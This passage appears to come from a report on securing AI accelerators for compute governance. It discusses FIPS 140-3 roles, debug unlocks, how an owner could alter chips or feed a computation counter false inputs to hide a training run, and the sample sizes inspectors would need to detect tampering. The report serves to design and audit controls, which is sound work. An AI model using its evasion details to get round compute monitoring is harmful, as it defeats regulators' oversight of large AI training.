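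An accelerator's root of trust might resemble a smartcard chip, even though most of the accelerator does not. Eurosmart (2021), a trade association, drafted a separate profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, with requirements from the same family of limits. A certificate for the subsystem would not cover a computation counter elsewhere on the accelerator.

The US government's FIPS 140-3 standard deals with maintenance more directly. *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the consultancy Corsec, lists three roles: crypto officer, user and maintenance. Only the crypto officer is compulsory. Under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, a vendor had to declare a maintenance role if its product allowed maintenance, according to the test requirements in Mozilla's *VE 14*. At the top three of the four security levels, the vendor also had to specify how people in each role would authenticate themselves.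 FIPS 140-2 required the product to erase its unprotected keys whenever someone entered or left the maintenance role.

The physical rules also require erasure. According to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a level 3 product must detect tampering at removable covers and doors and immediately erase all its unprotected secrets. A level 4 product must detect tampering anywhere on the enclosure. A maker might argue that an encrypted key is protected and need not be erased. Intel's SGX root keys were encrypted in the fuses, but Ermolov extracted the key that decrypts them.

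NIST keeps revising its guidance on FIPS 140-3, and in April 2026 it substantially rewrote the definition of memory that can't be reconfigured (*FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*). The definition now distinguishes one-time programmable technologies from rewritable ones, and the guidance specifies what evidence a maker needs. Atmel's "fuse", which ultraviolet light could reset, should not meet this definition.

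FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, whose latest edition is ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025). ISO/IEC defines a debugging technique as one that makes it possible to bypass security controls, and warns that conformity alone doesn't ensure that a product is secure. None of the three roles in Corsec's list is for an outside checker. These schemes mainly serve organisations that want to protect their own data, so a regulator would need extra tests that treat the owner as the attacker and assume the maker will sign whatever the owner requests.

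### From a published design to a finished chip

The way a published design is organised affects how well rival experts can audit it. Petrie and Aarne point out that spreading security functions throughout an accelerator makes them harder to disable but also harder to audit. They suggest putting the functions in a dedicated block, which the maker could publish without revealing the rest of the chip.

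Anyone can check published firmware fairly easily by compiling the source code and, if the build is repeatable, comparing the result with the maker's file, but nobody can check a chip this way. Software turns its source code into logic gates and can change the design in the process, as when it built OpenTitan's erasure command with two registers instead of four. Engineers then arrange the gates into a layout, a factory prints the layout on silicon, and a tester burns the fuses. Somebody could add an unlock at any of these stages without changing the published code.

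An inspector learns very little by trying to unlock a finished chip, because a chip that rejects a million wrong tokens may still accept the right one. Reading the chip's life-cycle state is more useful. OpenTitan keeps the life-cycle controller's port accessible in every state, even on a scrapped chip, so that a tool can read the state. An inspector could check thousands of chips this way without opening any of them, provided that nobody had altered the controller to report a false state.

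To find such an alteration, the inspector has to take chips apart and compare the circuits with the design. If the maker changed the masks, every chip will have the same alteration, so one sample might be enough. But an H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and the change might affect only a few of them. A small change in the chemical treatment of the silicon can alter how a gate behaves without changing the wiring above it, so the inspector could miss it even with a good image of the wiring.

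If only some chips are altered, the inspector also needs luck. Suppose a fraction f of a large shipment is altered and the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. The number of random samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

| Share of chips altered | Samples needed | Value of the samples at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
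| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

Sampling therefore works best against an owner who needs many altered chips. If the owner has 100,000 accelerators and must alter 1,000 of them to hide a large training run, a few hundred samples should include at least one altered chip. If one altered chip is enough to get a useful key, the inspector would have to destroy 95,000 of the 100,000 for the same chance of finding it.

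Petrie and colleagues believe that random inspections and other measures could make the supply chain trustworthy enough, but they don't work out the details. The inspectors would have to choose the samples themselves, because a manufacturer that chose them could leave out the altered chips.

### The price of giving up repair access

Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough upper limit on how often accelerators fail. At most 363 of its 466 interruptions (78%) were unexpected hardware faults, or about 15 a year for every 100 GPUs. The rate of GPU failures must be lower, because some of these faults were in other equipment.

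Many GPUs also work again after a restart. If, for illustration, one hardware interruption in five led to a returned GPU, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would return about 490 a year. If those went into RMA, as OpenTitan and Caliptra define it, the owner would lose them anyway. Banning RMA therefore wouldn't leave the owner with fewer working chips, but the maker would lose the chance to find out what went wrong.

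Banning the signed unlock in service could make the owner lose some chips that debugging in place would have saved. If that were one in five of those 490 GPUs, the owner would lose another 98 a year. At $30,000 each, that is $2.9 million a year, or 0.6% of what the cluster's GPUs cost, and about 2.5% over four years.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost for added security hardware of 1 to 2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with strong support from top leaders. By that standard, 2.5% is affordable if regulation requires it, though the 2.5% estimate depends heavily on two invented fractions. Meta's totals don't show how many faults engineers could have diagnosed only through a debug port, and a regulator should ask manufacturers for that number before imposing a ban.

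The bigger loss may be that the maker learns less from chips that fail in use. If a new accelerator has a design flaw that appears after six months of heavy use, scan data from the first failures could help the maker fix it before thousands more chips fail. The maker could run its own unlocked samples under similar conditions, but it would need a lot of them. If a flaw affects one chip in 1,000, a test of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of missing it.

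Owners can limit the disruption from hardware failures by keeping spares. Petrie and Aarne list two ways to keep a sealed system reliable: allowing regular maintenance, or configuring the system to tolerate partial hardware failure. Tolerating partial failure suits a large AI company, which can move work to another GPU, better than a university with a single server.

A maker may be able to give up only part of its access. Most of an accelerator's area does arithmetic or moves data, and engineers could keep scan access to those parts while permanently closing off the root of trust, the computation counter and the licence check. Caliptra's signed unlock already divides scan access in this way. The closed part would have to clear its secrets before scan started elsewhere. The designer would also have to show that no open scan chain could change the counter's inputs, since an owner could otherwise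 feed the counter zeros without altering the counter itself.
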